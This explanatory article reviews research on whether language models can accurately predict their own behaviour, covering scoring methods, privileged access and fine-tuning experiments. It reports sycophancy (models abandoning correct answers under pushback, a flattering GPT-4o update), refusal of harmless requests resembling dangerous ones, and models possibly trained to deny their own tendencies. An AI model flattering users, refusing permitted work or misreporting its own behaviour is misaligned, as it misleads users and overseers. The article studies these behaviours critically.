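# How well language models predict tendencies that no one deliberately trained into them

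## Untargeted tendencies, implanted quirks and how self-reports are scored

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. Each model has tendencies that its developer did not plan and often discovers only by measuring its behaviour. For example, it may abandon correct answers when a user objects, or treat otherwise identical loan applicants differently by age. Measuring is slow and covers few situations. An alternative is to ask the model about itself. Models answer such questions fluently, and a growing number of experiments compare their answers with what they do.

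In early results, models can often describe odd habits that researchers trained into them, but they seem considerably worse at describing habits that nobody put there deliberately. To find out whether that gap is real, and whether the origin of a habit explains it, researchers need to sort habits by how they arose and score the answers so that lucky or generic guesses get no credit.

### How training leaves tendencies behind

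*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains for students how developers build a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of unlabelled text, often trillions of word-pieces, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) so that it gives higher probability to the word-piece that comes next. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, along with the slants of its sources. Cleaning the data can also affect what the model learns, because automatic toxicity filters sometimes remove harmless writing in dialects such as African American English.

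Post-training turns this raw text predictor into an assistant. The developer usually starts by training the model on examples of instructions and good replies. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or another model compare replies, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate "reward model" to imitate the human comparisons, and trains the assistant to score well with it. Preference tuning can reinforce anything that tends to accompany the preferred replies, along with the quality the raters had in mind.

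Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and researchers do it to build experimental models because a run takes minutes to hours, while pretraining a large commercial model can take months. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour well outside the dataset's subject.

An *untargeted tendency* is a regularity in a model's behaviour that comes from pretraining or ordinary post-training and that no one set out to train. An *implanted quirk* is a specific behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. A typical example is a preference for risky decisions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) summarises Betley and colleagues (2025) as finding that models with such a quirk can describe it when asked. A *side effect* is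 an unintended change in behaviour that fine-tuning causes. Side effects are useful evidence because they are unintended, like untargeted tendencies, but as recent as implanted quirks.

### Cases near the line

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's view when it should be corrected, is the standard example of an untargeted tendency. The usual explanation is that human raters like agreement, the reward model learns this, and training amplifies it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation. It analyzed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose.

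Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the amplification step mathematically. Suppose that before preference tuning a model gives reply y with probability P(y), and that the reward model gives that reply the score r(y). An idealised version of RLHF produces new probabilities

P′(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(β · r(y)),

where β stands for how hard training pushes towards reward. Now take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the share of the original model's replies that agree with it. When β is small, the share of agreeing replies changes by roughly

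β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of the others).

So sycophancy grows when agreement scores better than correction on average. The factor p(1 − p) also means that training can't amplify agreement in a model that never agreed to begin with. On this account, both pretraining and preference tuning contribute to sycophancy.

The evidence for the first link in the chain, that raters prefer agreement, looks weaker than it did. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies in three preference datasets and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This margin was often largest where the user was right. On moral or interpersonal claims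 that were plainly wrong, raters in one dataset favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other sources of sycophancy. Inserting a matching user profile just before the question, without any training, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

None of these routes involves anyone wanting flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, an episode that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions. Sycophancy therefore counts as untargeted, but "untargeted" describes only what developers intended. The training signal may still have rewarded the behaviour many times.

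Van Duijn and colleagues list the refusal of malicious prompts among the stated aims of safety training, so a model's correct report that it refuses dangerous requests, such as helping to build weapons, describes a policy its developer deliberately trained into it. That policy is neither an untargeted tendency nor an implanted quirk, and the report is poor evidence about either. Refusing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as ordinary chemistry homework, is an untargeted tendency because developers do not want it.

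A model may have been trained to say "I am unbiased" even though no one trained its biases into it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) discusses the parallel case of "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". The statement is true when GPT-4o produces it, but the model most likely got it from its fine-tuning data or its prompt, and can repeat it without any knowledge of its own workings. Developers also use fine-tuning to give a model a persona, and some train it towards written principles such as fairness and honesty. A claim to be unbiased could easily come from that training, and would then be accurate only if the model happened to be unbiased. Checking the claim therefore requires measuring the bias itself.

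### What researchers ask models about

A *self-report* is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour without seeing that behaviour. A *self-prediction* is a self-report that researchers can score against measurements of that behaviour. The questions used to elicit self-reports vary a good deal in what they require of the model.

Some self-reports are predictions about a single answer, such as whether the model would respond to a given prompt with an even or an odd number. Researchers check the prediction by sending the model the same prompt in a separate conversation. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might make such predictions by self-simulation, computing the answer internally and then reading off the relevant property.

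An *attribute weight* is how much a feature counts in a model's choices. When a model picks between flats, for example, price may count for more than size. Researchers estimate these weights from many choices and compare them with the ones the model reports. They distinguish *native weights*, which the model already had, from *instilled weights*, which it got from fine-tuning. More broadly, a model's *stated preference* is what it says it prefers, while its *revealed preference* is what its choices show.

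A model can also describe a general trait ("I tend to be cautious"), and someone then has to decide which behaviour would make the description true. Finally, researchers ask for a rate across situations, such as how often the model would abandon a correct answer to a law question if the user objected. Simulating one conversation is not enough to answer this, because a rate is defined over many conversations.

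This variety makes it harder to compare implanted quirks with untargeted tendencies. If researchers mostly ask models about traits when studying quirks, but ask for rates when studying untargeted tendencies, the difference in questions alone could produce a gap in accuracy.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the natural score for single answers, but it needs a baseline. Binder and colleagues use the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time, so a self-prediction score of 78% would fail to beat the baseline.

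Predictions of rates need other measures, and *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a study of nine behavioural evaluations, uses several. To illustrate them, the table shows four invented sets of predictions for an invented model that caves to pushback on 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of questions in five topics respectively.

| Invented predictor | Predicted rates (%) | Correlation | Average signed error (points) | Average absolute error (points) |
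|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | −30 | 30 |
| Same guess everywhere | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | undefined | 0 | 12 |
| Right order, too low | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 1.00 | −15 | 15 |
| Average of other models' measured rates | 12, 18, 33, 41, 46 | 0.98 | 0 | 2.4 |

The Pearson correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates. It equals the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. If all the predictions are identical, their standard deviation is zero, so r is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar score such predictions as zero, which is reasonable because a model that answers "0%" to everything doesn't help find the topics where it gives in most.

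Correlation ignores the overall level, though. The predictions of 5 to 25% rank the topics perfectly but are 15 points too low on average. Signed error (predicted minus measured, averaged over topics) measures this gap, and a negative value for a harmful behaviour means that the predictions make the model look better than it is. Absolute error can also mislead, since the uninformative guess of 30% for every topic has an average error of 12 points, lower than the 15 points for the perfectly ordered predictions. The order is enough to decide where to test first, but a decision about whether to release the model also requires the level.

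Measured rates are uncertain. If a model caves on a topic 10% of the time and researchers try 20 questions, there is about a one-in-eight chance that they see no caving. Because of this sampling error, even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1, and the highest correlation it could reach is called the *noise ceiling*. In the invented example, the ceiling would be about 0.85 with 20 questions per topic and nearer 0.6 with five. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by repeatedly simulating the measurement and checking how well the simulated results agree with one another. They drop any combination of model and evaluation whose ceiling is below about 0.71, where noise outweighs signal. Without that step, a low score could mean either that the model predicts its own behaviour poorly or that the measured rates were too noisy to predict.

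The last row of the table is a *cross-model baseline*, which predicts one model's behaviour using only the measured behaviour of other models. It does very well here because the invented model caves on much the same topics as the others. A *generic-subject question* serves a similar purpose. Researchers ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general and check whether those answers predict its behaviour any worse than its answers about itself.

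Blandfort and Pawar use the baseline to estimate how much of the variation in a model's rates is particular to that model, and so how much it could know about itself in particular. They take the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, divide it by the noise ceiling, square the result and subtract it from 1. In the invented example, this would give about 3% of the variation between topics if the measurements were free of noise. A failed self-prediction there would be weak evidence about self-knowledge, because almost nothing distinguishes this model from its peers. The estimate is an upper limit, and it depends on which models are used for comparison.

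### Privileged access

Suppose the invented model had predicted its own rates with a correlation of 0.98. It might have drawn on some record of its own behaviour, or equally on general knowledge of which topics AI systems make mistakes on, which any other model could have used. To separate these possibilities, researchers borrow the idea of *privileged access* from philosophy. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person knows about directly but everyone else has to infer from outward signs.

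In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to a looser proposal in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that the internal state help cause an accurate report. Song and colleagues object that a patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever would count as introspecting under this proposal.

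They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. The models' answers followed the style of the text. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always answered high when the prompt called for a "crazy" sentence and low when it called for a factual one. A model judged its own temperature no better than a different model did from the same prompt and sentence.

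In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a report as showing privileged access only if it depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. They re-examined experiments in which models learned, from a few examples, to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, so the models' success did not show that they were reading their own states. In a related test, Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. For introspection in their strict sense, a model must have privileged access and also represent its own states as such. Predicting a tendency does not require the second condition.

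The two definitions differ on self-simulation, in which a model predicts its answer by internally computing it. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access. It is doubtful that it meets Song and colleagues' definition as written, since a third party could send the model the same prompt and look at the answer, probably with no more computation. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access. For experiments on tendencies, a workable definition of privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same prompts and records lacks. Experimenters can test for it by giving another predictor those prompts and records and seeing whether the model still does better.

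A low score is also ambiguous. A model that answers "0%" for every topic may have no information about when it gives in, or post-training may have taught it to deny the behaviour, and the correlation would be the same in both cases.

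## Predicting the answer to a single prompt

A model's predictions about its answer to a single prompt are the easiest self-reports to check, and they often concern tendencies that nobody planned. OpenAI presumably never decided which animal GPT-4o should name after "sheep, lion, cow", but the model will tend to name some animals more than others.

### The hypothetical question

Binder and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test. They ask a model to suppose it had received an ordinary prompt and to predict a property of its reply, such as the second character, the first word, whether it starts with a vowel, or whether it picks the more wealth-seeking of two options. They ask for a property rather than the whole reply because a model could produce the reply by ignoring the hypothetical and just answering the prompt. The model must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.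 The researchers compare its prediction with its reply to the bare prompt at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes the model give its most probable reply.

Before fine-tuning, models only roughly matched a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, each paired with the correct answer for that model. The training prompts came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and choices about money or power. The test prompts came from six other datasets, including sequences of animals and story openings, but the questions covered the same properties of the reply. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The fine-tuned model still did not beat the baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its reply.

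The 32.6% is hard to interpret because Binder and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong prediction. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes explaining that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Some of the 17-point rise probably comes from GPT-4o learning to answer these questions instead of refusing.

### A second model trained on the same records

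To test whether the trained models had simply learned how language models usually continue a list of animals, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples, and compared the two on new prompts. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's replies reached 31.8%. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain the result. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. In a separate run, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data would not have closed the gap. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

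The models also learned something about how likely their different replies were, although the training examples recorded only the single most probable one. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, for example, it should predict "a" as the second letter with 70% probability. On the second letter of animal names, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7. The gap was 21.3 points for another model trained on Llama's replies. Llama showed no clear advantage over that model when the property was an ethical stance or membership of a list of options.

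In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data paired these replies with ordinary prompts and included no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where this fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The model's predictions had therefore partly shifted with its behaviour, although no training example described the change.

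### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose that a model simulates its own reply within the single computation that produces the next token. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model would internally compute "Fuji" and then output "u". They did not examine a model's internals to confirm this, but the explanation fits their results. A model that simulates its reply uses its current weights, so its predictions will change when its behaviour does. Simulating the whole distribution of likely replies would also give it roughly the right probabilities.

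Self-simulation would also explain the failures. In earlier trials, most models could not beat the baseline when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. Each of these depends on a long stretch of text, which a model can't easily compute in one step.

If models predict single answers by simulating their own replies, they can do so without knowing about any standing tendency. A model could correctly predict the wealth-seeking choice on each of a hundred prompts without having any information that it leans towards wealth. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that models might predict concrete cases and still be unable to state their general goals. Self-simulation should also work equally well however a tendency arose, since habits from pretraining and implanted quirks both affect the simulated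 reply. Tests of single answers are therefore unlikely to show a difference in how well models predict untargeted tendencies and implanted quirks.

Of the behaviors Binder and colleagues tested, sycophancy under pushback is the closest to a standing tendency. They showed a model a question and its own answer, and asked whether it would change the answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" After training on records of its own behavior, Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same records, reached 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether an opinion in the prompt would sway them.

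Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, offer a possible exception to the limit on long replies. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 difficult ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and measured its choices in three ways. It reasoned in writing before choosing, it chose immediately, or it predicted immediately what it would choose after reasoning. For each pair of distributions they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

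KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)],

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as q departs from p. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were, which Naphade and colleagues take as proof that the model has access to decisions it has not yet worked out.

A simpler reading is that the model gives a more considered answer when asked for one. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this some support. When asked to predict its choice, Qwen3-32B spread its attention (how heavily it weights each earlier word at each step) more evenly over the text than when asked to choose immediately. Copying this pattern into an immediate-choice run reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two runs. The researchers conjecture that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. That would improve the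 answer without giving the model any information about itself. Having a different model predict GPT-5.2's reasoned choices would help test this reading.

### Similar models as a control

Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies, or from different generations at one company. Such models differ in many ways, and each resembles itself more than any other. A model's answers about language and its behaviour both come from the same training, so they may agree even if the model doesn't use one to produce the other. If that explains the agreement, a nearly identical model would predict the model's behaviour just as well.

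Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) built their test around this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They studied the probabilities that models assign to strings of words, which are the most direct product of pretraining, and nobody chooses what probability a particular sentence should get. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. None of the models was trained to predict itself.

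For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one grammatical detail, a model's direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues also asked the models questions such as which of two sentences was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable. They computed a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of the two permitted answers, averaging over both orders when the prompt showed both sentences. They then correlated model A's ΔMeta with model B's ΔDirect for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, the correlation should be higher when A and B are the same model than similarity alone would predict.

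On grammar, the researchers analysed 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed at least a little. The models scored well above chance both when they answered questions and when the researchers compared probabilities, so they evidently understood the questions. But the two measures agreed poorly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of its twins or of other models in its family, though they predicted unrelated models' probabilities slightly worse. When the regression controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was 0.05 lower than the correlation for pairs of different models, whether or not they came from the same family.

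Predicting words is a simpler task, and closer to self-simulation. The models chose between two continuations of a text, on 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random words. The nonsense and random words have no correct continuation, so individual models' quirks should show more there. Again, a model had no advantage in predicting itself, and the result held when Song and colleagues looked only at the largest models.

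These findings fit Binder and colleagues' results for models without special training. Llama 70B and GPT-4o tracked their own behaviour better than other models', but only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and it did so narrowly. The dispute is about what the special training adds. Song and colleagues suggest that the own-model advantage might come from that training combined with uncontrolled differences between the models.

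Their control has a weakness because the twin models' probabilities were not significantly less similar to each other than a model's were to its own. Even a model that read its own probabilities perfectly would therefore score only slightly better on itself than on its twin. The regression across all pairs partly avoids this problem, but it relies on comparisons between less similar models, which also differ in other ways.

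Naphade and colleagues, by contrast, found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves without fine-tuning. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, and models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Besides the dilemmas, a model has to predict a given word of its reply (from the first to the tenth), identify which of five similar questions produced one of its replies, and recover a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. Across tasks and models, each model generally did better on itself than other models did on it (p = 0.021). Models scored 38% to 60% on word prediction but over 90% on the clues, which left little room for differences on that task. The study compared each model with the average score of the other models and did not adjust for how similar the models were, so the advantage could arise just because each model resembles itself most.

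Naphade and colleagues also tried to show how such an ability could arise, by giving a model arbitrary tendencies. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 500 questions, using 50 randomly generated labels as the first or second word of the reply. They then asked the model what its first or second word would probably be, which the training data had not included, and it often gave the right label. For the first word, however, the right prediction is the same label that the model was trained to give in reply to the question, so it could have ignored the request for a prediction and simply answered the question. Binder and colleagues had asked about properties of the reply to rule this out. Naphade and colleagues also made the task easier by restricting the model's output to the 50 labels. The experiment shows that a model can give a newly trained response when the question is worded differently,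 but leaves open whether the model had any information about its new tendency.

### Whether an edit would change the answer

Users and auditors are more likely to ask whether a different prompt would have changed a model's answer than to ask what the second letter of its reply would be. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions. In the basic task, the model sees an original prompt and an edited one and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. The researchers check the prediction by sampling several replies to each prompt and comparing the most common answers. There are eight other tasks, including estimating how often an edit would change the answer, choosing the part of a prompt with the most influence, and predicting how often a given feature would appear in the reply. The prompts cover mathematics, programming,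 safety and social bias.

Zeng and colleagues calculate each model's skill by subtracting a dummy predictor's score from the model's own. The dummy predictor uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour, such as its most common answer or average rate. A skill of 0 means the model predicts no better than the dummy predictor, and the maximum is 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147. More capable models did not reliably do better, and on the basic task some smaller models beat several of the strongest. Rewording the questions changed the average raw score by at most 0.02.

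Some of the errors are easy to follow because these models, unlike Binder and colleagues', could write out their reasoning first. In one case, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted no change.

In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a small programming task would use at least one of a list of built-in functions. Its reasoning described one of them, `max()`, as the usual choice. Only one of five samples used any function on the list. Opus 4.7 also received a puzzle with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It identified that instruction as the strongest influence on its answer, but none of the samples followed it. In both cases, the written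 reasoning described what a sensible programmer or an obedient assistant would do, which differed from what the model usually did.

Zeng and colleagues found that training helped. They drew on about 100 public datasets and had a second model propose edits meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it unchanged. They kept an edit only if samples from the target model confirmed the effect. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving up to one point for an accurate report and half a point for the correct format. Training on the full mixture of tasks raised average skill in all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B). Training on a single task often improved some of the others, though unevenly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer robustly to other kinds of question.

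The improvements were small on the benchmark's scale. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, training on a single task raised average skill from −0.007 to a peak of 0.070. Training on multi-turn conversations, in which the model predicted how a judge would score its behaviour after an edit, improved the main benchmark scores of Llama and GPT-OSS-20B but lowered those of Qwen3-8B.

Zeng and colleagues then had trained models predict one another, with mixed results. Trained Qwen predicted how often edits would change Llama's answers better than trained Llama did, but there was an own-model advantage between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gains don't consistently come from privileged access and that general ability matters at least as much. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar also tried for predicting rates, can teach it useful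 regularities that any sufficiently capable observer could learn too.

### Whether the answer will be correct

Training also shapes which questions a model gets right and wrong, though nobody designs that pattern in detail. Binder and colleagues describe *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) as finding mixed but generally positive evidence that models predict their own correctness better than other models do.

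Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for the information a model would need to make such predictions. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read a question, and trained simple classifiers on that activity to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained other classifiers to predict the same outcomes from the activity of different models reading the same question. If a model has private information about its own correctness, the classifier trained on that model's activity should do better. The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen question the model gets right above a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Chance is 0.5.

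The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics. On the full test sets, classifiers predicted a model's mistakes from its own activity little or no better than from another model's. This may be because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones. A classifier can therefore predict Llama's mistakes from Gemma's activity by in effect predicting Gemma's mistakes, and the comparison would miss any information found only in Llama's activity.

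Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, using a model's own activity now gave an advantage of about 5%, statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics it gave none. The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that the model is looking up a fact in its own memory. The advantage may be limited to factual questions because Llama can have stored a date that another model has not, whereas any competent reader can judge how hard an equation is.

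The 5% is probably somewhat high. On questions where the two models disagree, any sign in Gemma's activity that Gemma will succeed wrongly suggests that Llama will too, so this test puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage exists only if Gemma's activity contains information specific to Gemma. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that models contain some private information about their factual knowledge, though it doesn't show that they can report it.

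### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less once their designs are side by side.

| Study | Trained to predict itself? | Written reasoning first? | Compared with | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | No | Different models trained on the same records | 13 to 17 points between GPT-4o and Llama 70B; none for pushback |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Other models, adjusted for similarity | None |
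| Naphade and colleagues | No | No | Average of other models, no adjustment | Present on average (p = 0.021) |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Another trained model | Inconsistent |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Not applicable (classifiers) | Not applicable | Classifiers using other models' activity | About 5% on disputed facts; none in mathematics |

The strongest positive result, from Binder and colleagues, lacks a comparison with a closely related model. A decisive test would train a second model, identical except for its random starting point, on records of the first model's behaviour. Both would then predict the first model's replies to prompts that the two answer differently, which would control for both similarity and consensus. The experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour partly does this, since the old and new versions were closely related. But Binder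 and colleagues report only how well the new version predicted the old and new behaviour, not how well the old version would have predicted the new behaviour.

Written reasoning also matters because it lets a model draw on general knowledge about how language models respond to edits. A more capable model can apply that knowledge to a weaker one. Zeng and colleagues' result for Qwen and Llama would be expected if most of the useful information were public knowledge of this kind. Binder and colleagues forbade written reasoning, which makes such knowledge harder to use and lets self-simulation contribute more.

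A model's advantage in predicting its own behavior also tends to appear where the relevant computation is short, such as choosing the next word or retrieving a fact. It mostly disappears where the outcome depends on a longer process, such as solving a mathematical problem or reacting to pushback. Song and colleagues' word-prediction task doesn't fit this pattern, because they found no advantage even though the computation is about as short as possible. Their models had no training in self-prediction, so one possibility is that models can simulate their replies but seldom do so until trained to. If so, the assistants people ordinarily question about themselves, which lack this training, will mostly answer from general knowledge, even about a single reply.

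## Reporting preferences and the weights behind choices

A model can predict the second letter of its reply by internally simulating that reply. Simulating one reply doesn't reveal the weight the model gives to price, because that weight exists only as a pattern across many choices. To report it correctly, the model needs either stored information about how it chooses or a good guess about how it probably chooses, and most experiments on preferences can't distinguish between the two.

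Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, come closest to separating them. They tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and measured instilled and native weights in both by the same method, which makes the two kinds of weights unusually easy to compare.

### One hundred fictional buyers

The researchers created 100 fictional agents, each of whom always made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five target weights at random between −100 and +100. They put the attributes on a common scale, multiplied each by its weight, and added the results, and the agent chose the option with the higher total. Because a weight was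 as likely to be negative as positive, Macbeth was as likely to prefer a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. Each model then made 50 new choices on each agent's behalf, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the model had learned.

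One of their prompts illustrates this estimation by having the model imagine being Jason Bourne and choose between two central vacuum systems. The table lists both systems, with invented weights for Bourne. The method divides the gap between A and B on each attribute by that attribute's full range, so the differences depend on the ranges, which are also invented.

| Attribute | A | B | Scaled difference (A − B) | Invented weight | Contribution |
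|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.5 | +80 | −40 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.1 | −60 | −6 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.4 | +10 | +4 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.4 | +40 | +16 |
| Filtration efficiency (%) | 97 | 95 | +0.2 | −20 | −4 |

The contributions add up to −30, so this Bourne picks B. The researchers see only the pick and have to work backwards. They use logistic regression, which assumes that

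P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅.

Here d₁ to d₅ are the scaled differences, w₁ to w₅ are the weights to be found, and w₀ allows for a general preference for the option listed first. Suppose every weight starts at zero, so that A and B look equally likely. The choice of B then pushes each weight in proportion to −0.5 × d. Suction gets a push of +0.25, noise −0.05, filtration −0.10, and capacity and hose reach −0.20 each. The first three pushes go the right way, but those on capacity and hose reach go the wrong way, because this Bourne likes both and just cared more about suction. Another pair, in which the machine with the longer hose also has the stronger suction, would push the weight on hose reach back up. After 50 varied choices, most such errors cancel.

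The fitted weights summarize a model's choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which fits similar regressions to choices between options with four attributes, treats the weights as a reconstruction rather than direct access to the truth. A model may make these choices without computing anything like a weighted sum.

### Reports of instilled weights

To collect the reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model ten more pairs per agent, again in separate conversations. They asked it to make the decision but output only how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and then averaged the ten answers. The model never saw its own choices, so it could not infer its weights from them.

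Fine-tuning had worked well. The weights estimated from the models' choices correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports were moderately accurate, correlating with these estimated weights at .54 and .50 respectively. The reports covered 500 attributes that nobody had described to the models in terms of weights.

The models might still have guessed part of the result from common sense, because the fine-tuning was imperfect and probably left a little of their original common sense in their choices. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models the same questions. Their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini, so common sense explains very little of the .54 and .50 correlations. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims in this area, call this the most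 carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

The control rules out guessing from general knowledge, but it does not establish privileged access. A statistician with the 5,000 training choices could estimate Macbeth's weights by the same regression, probably more accurately than the models reported them. Another language model fine-tuned on those choices might also do as well as the first. Plunkett and colleagues leave the mechanism open, noting that training on the choices may have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect, without any introspection. It is also unclear whether the preferences are the models' own, since each set of weights belongs to a named character. The models may simply have learned facts about Macbeth's taste in condos, which they could both act on and state.

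In a second experiment, the researchers tried to improve the reports by training. They further fine-tuned the models that already had the instilled weights, using one accurate report for each of 50 agents, and tested them on the other 50 agents. They repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini.

The examples of accurate reports used the target weights, although the models' actual weights differed slightly. Plunkett and colleagues chose the target weights because the differences probably reflected common-sense leanings, such as a remaining preference for large condos, and they did not want the training to succeed by teaching the models to report those. A model that recited the target weights perfectly would therefore have scored only .84 or .87 against its actual weights. The trained models were not far below that, and they were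 close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own attribute weights, which is about .80.

### Reports of native weights

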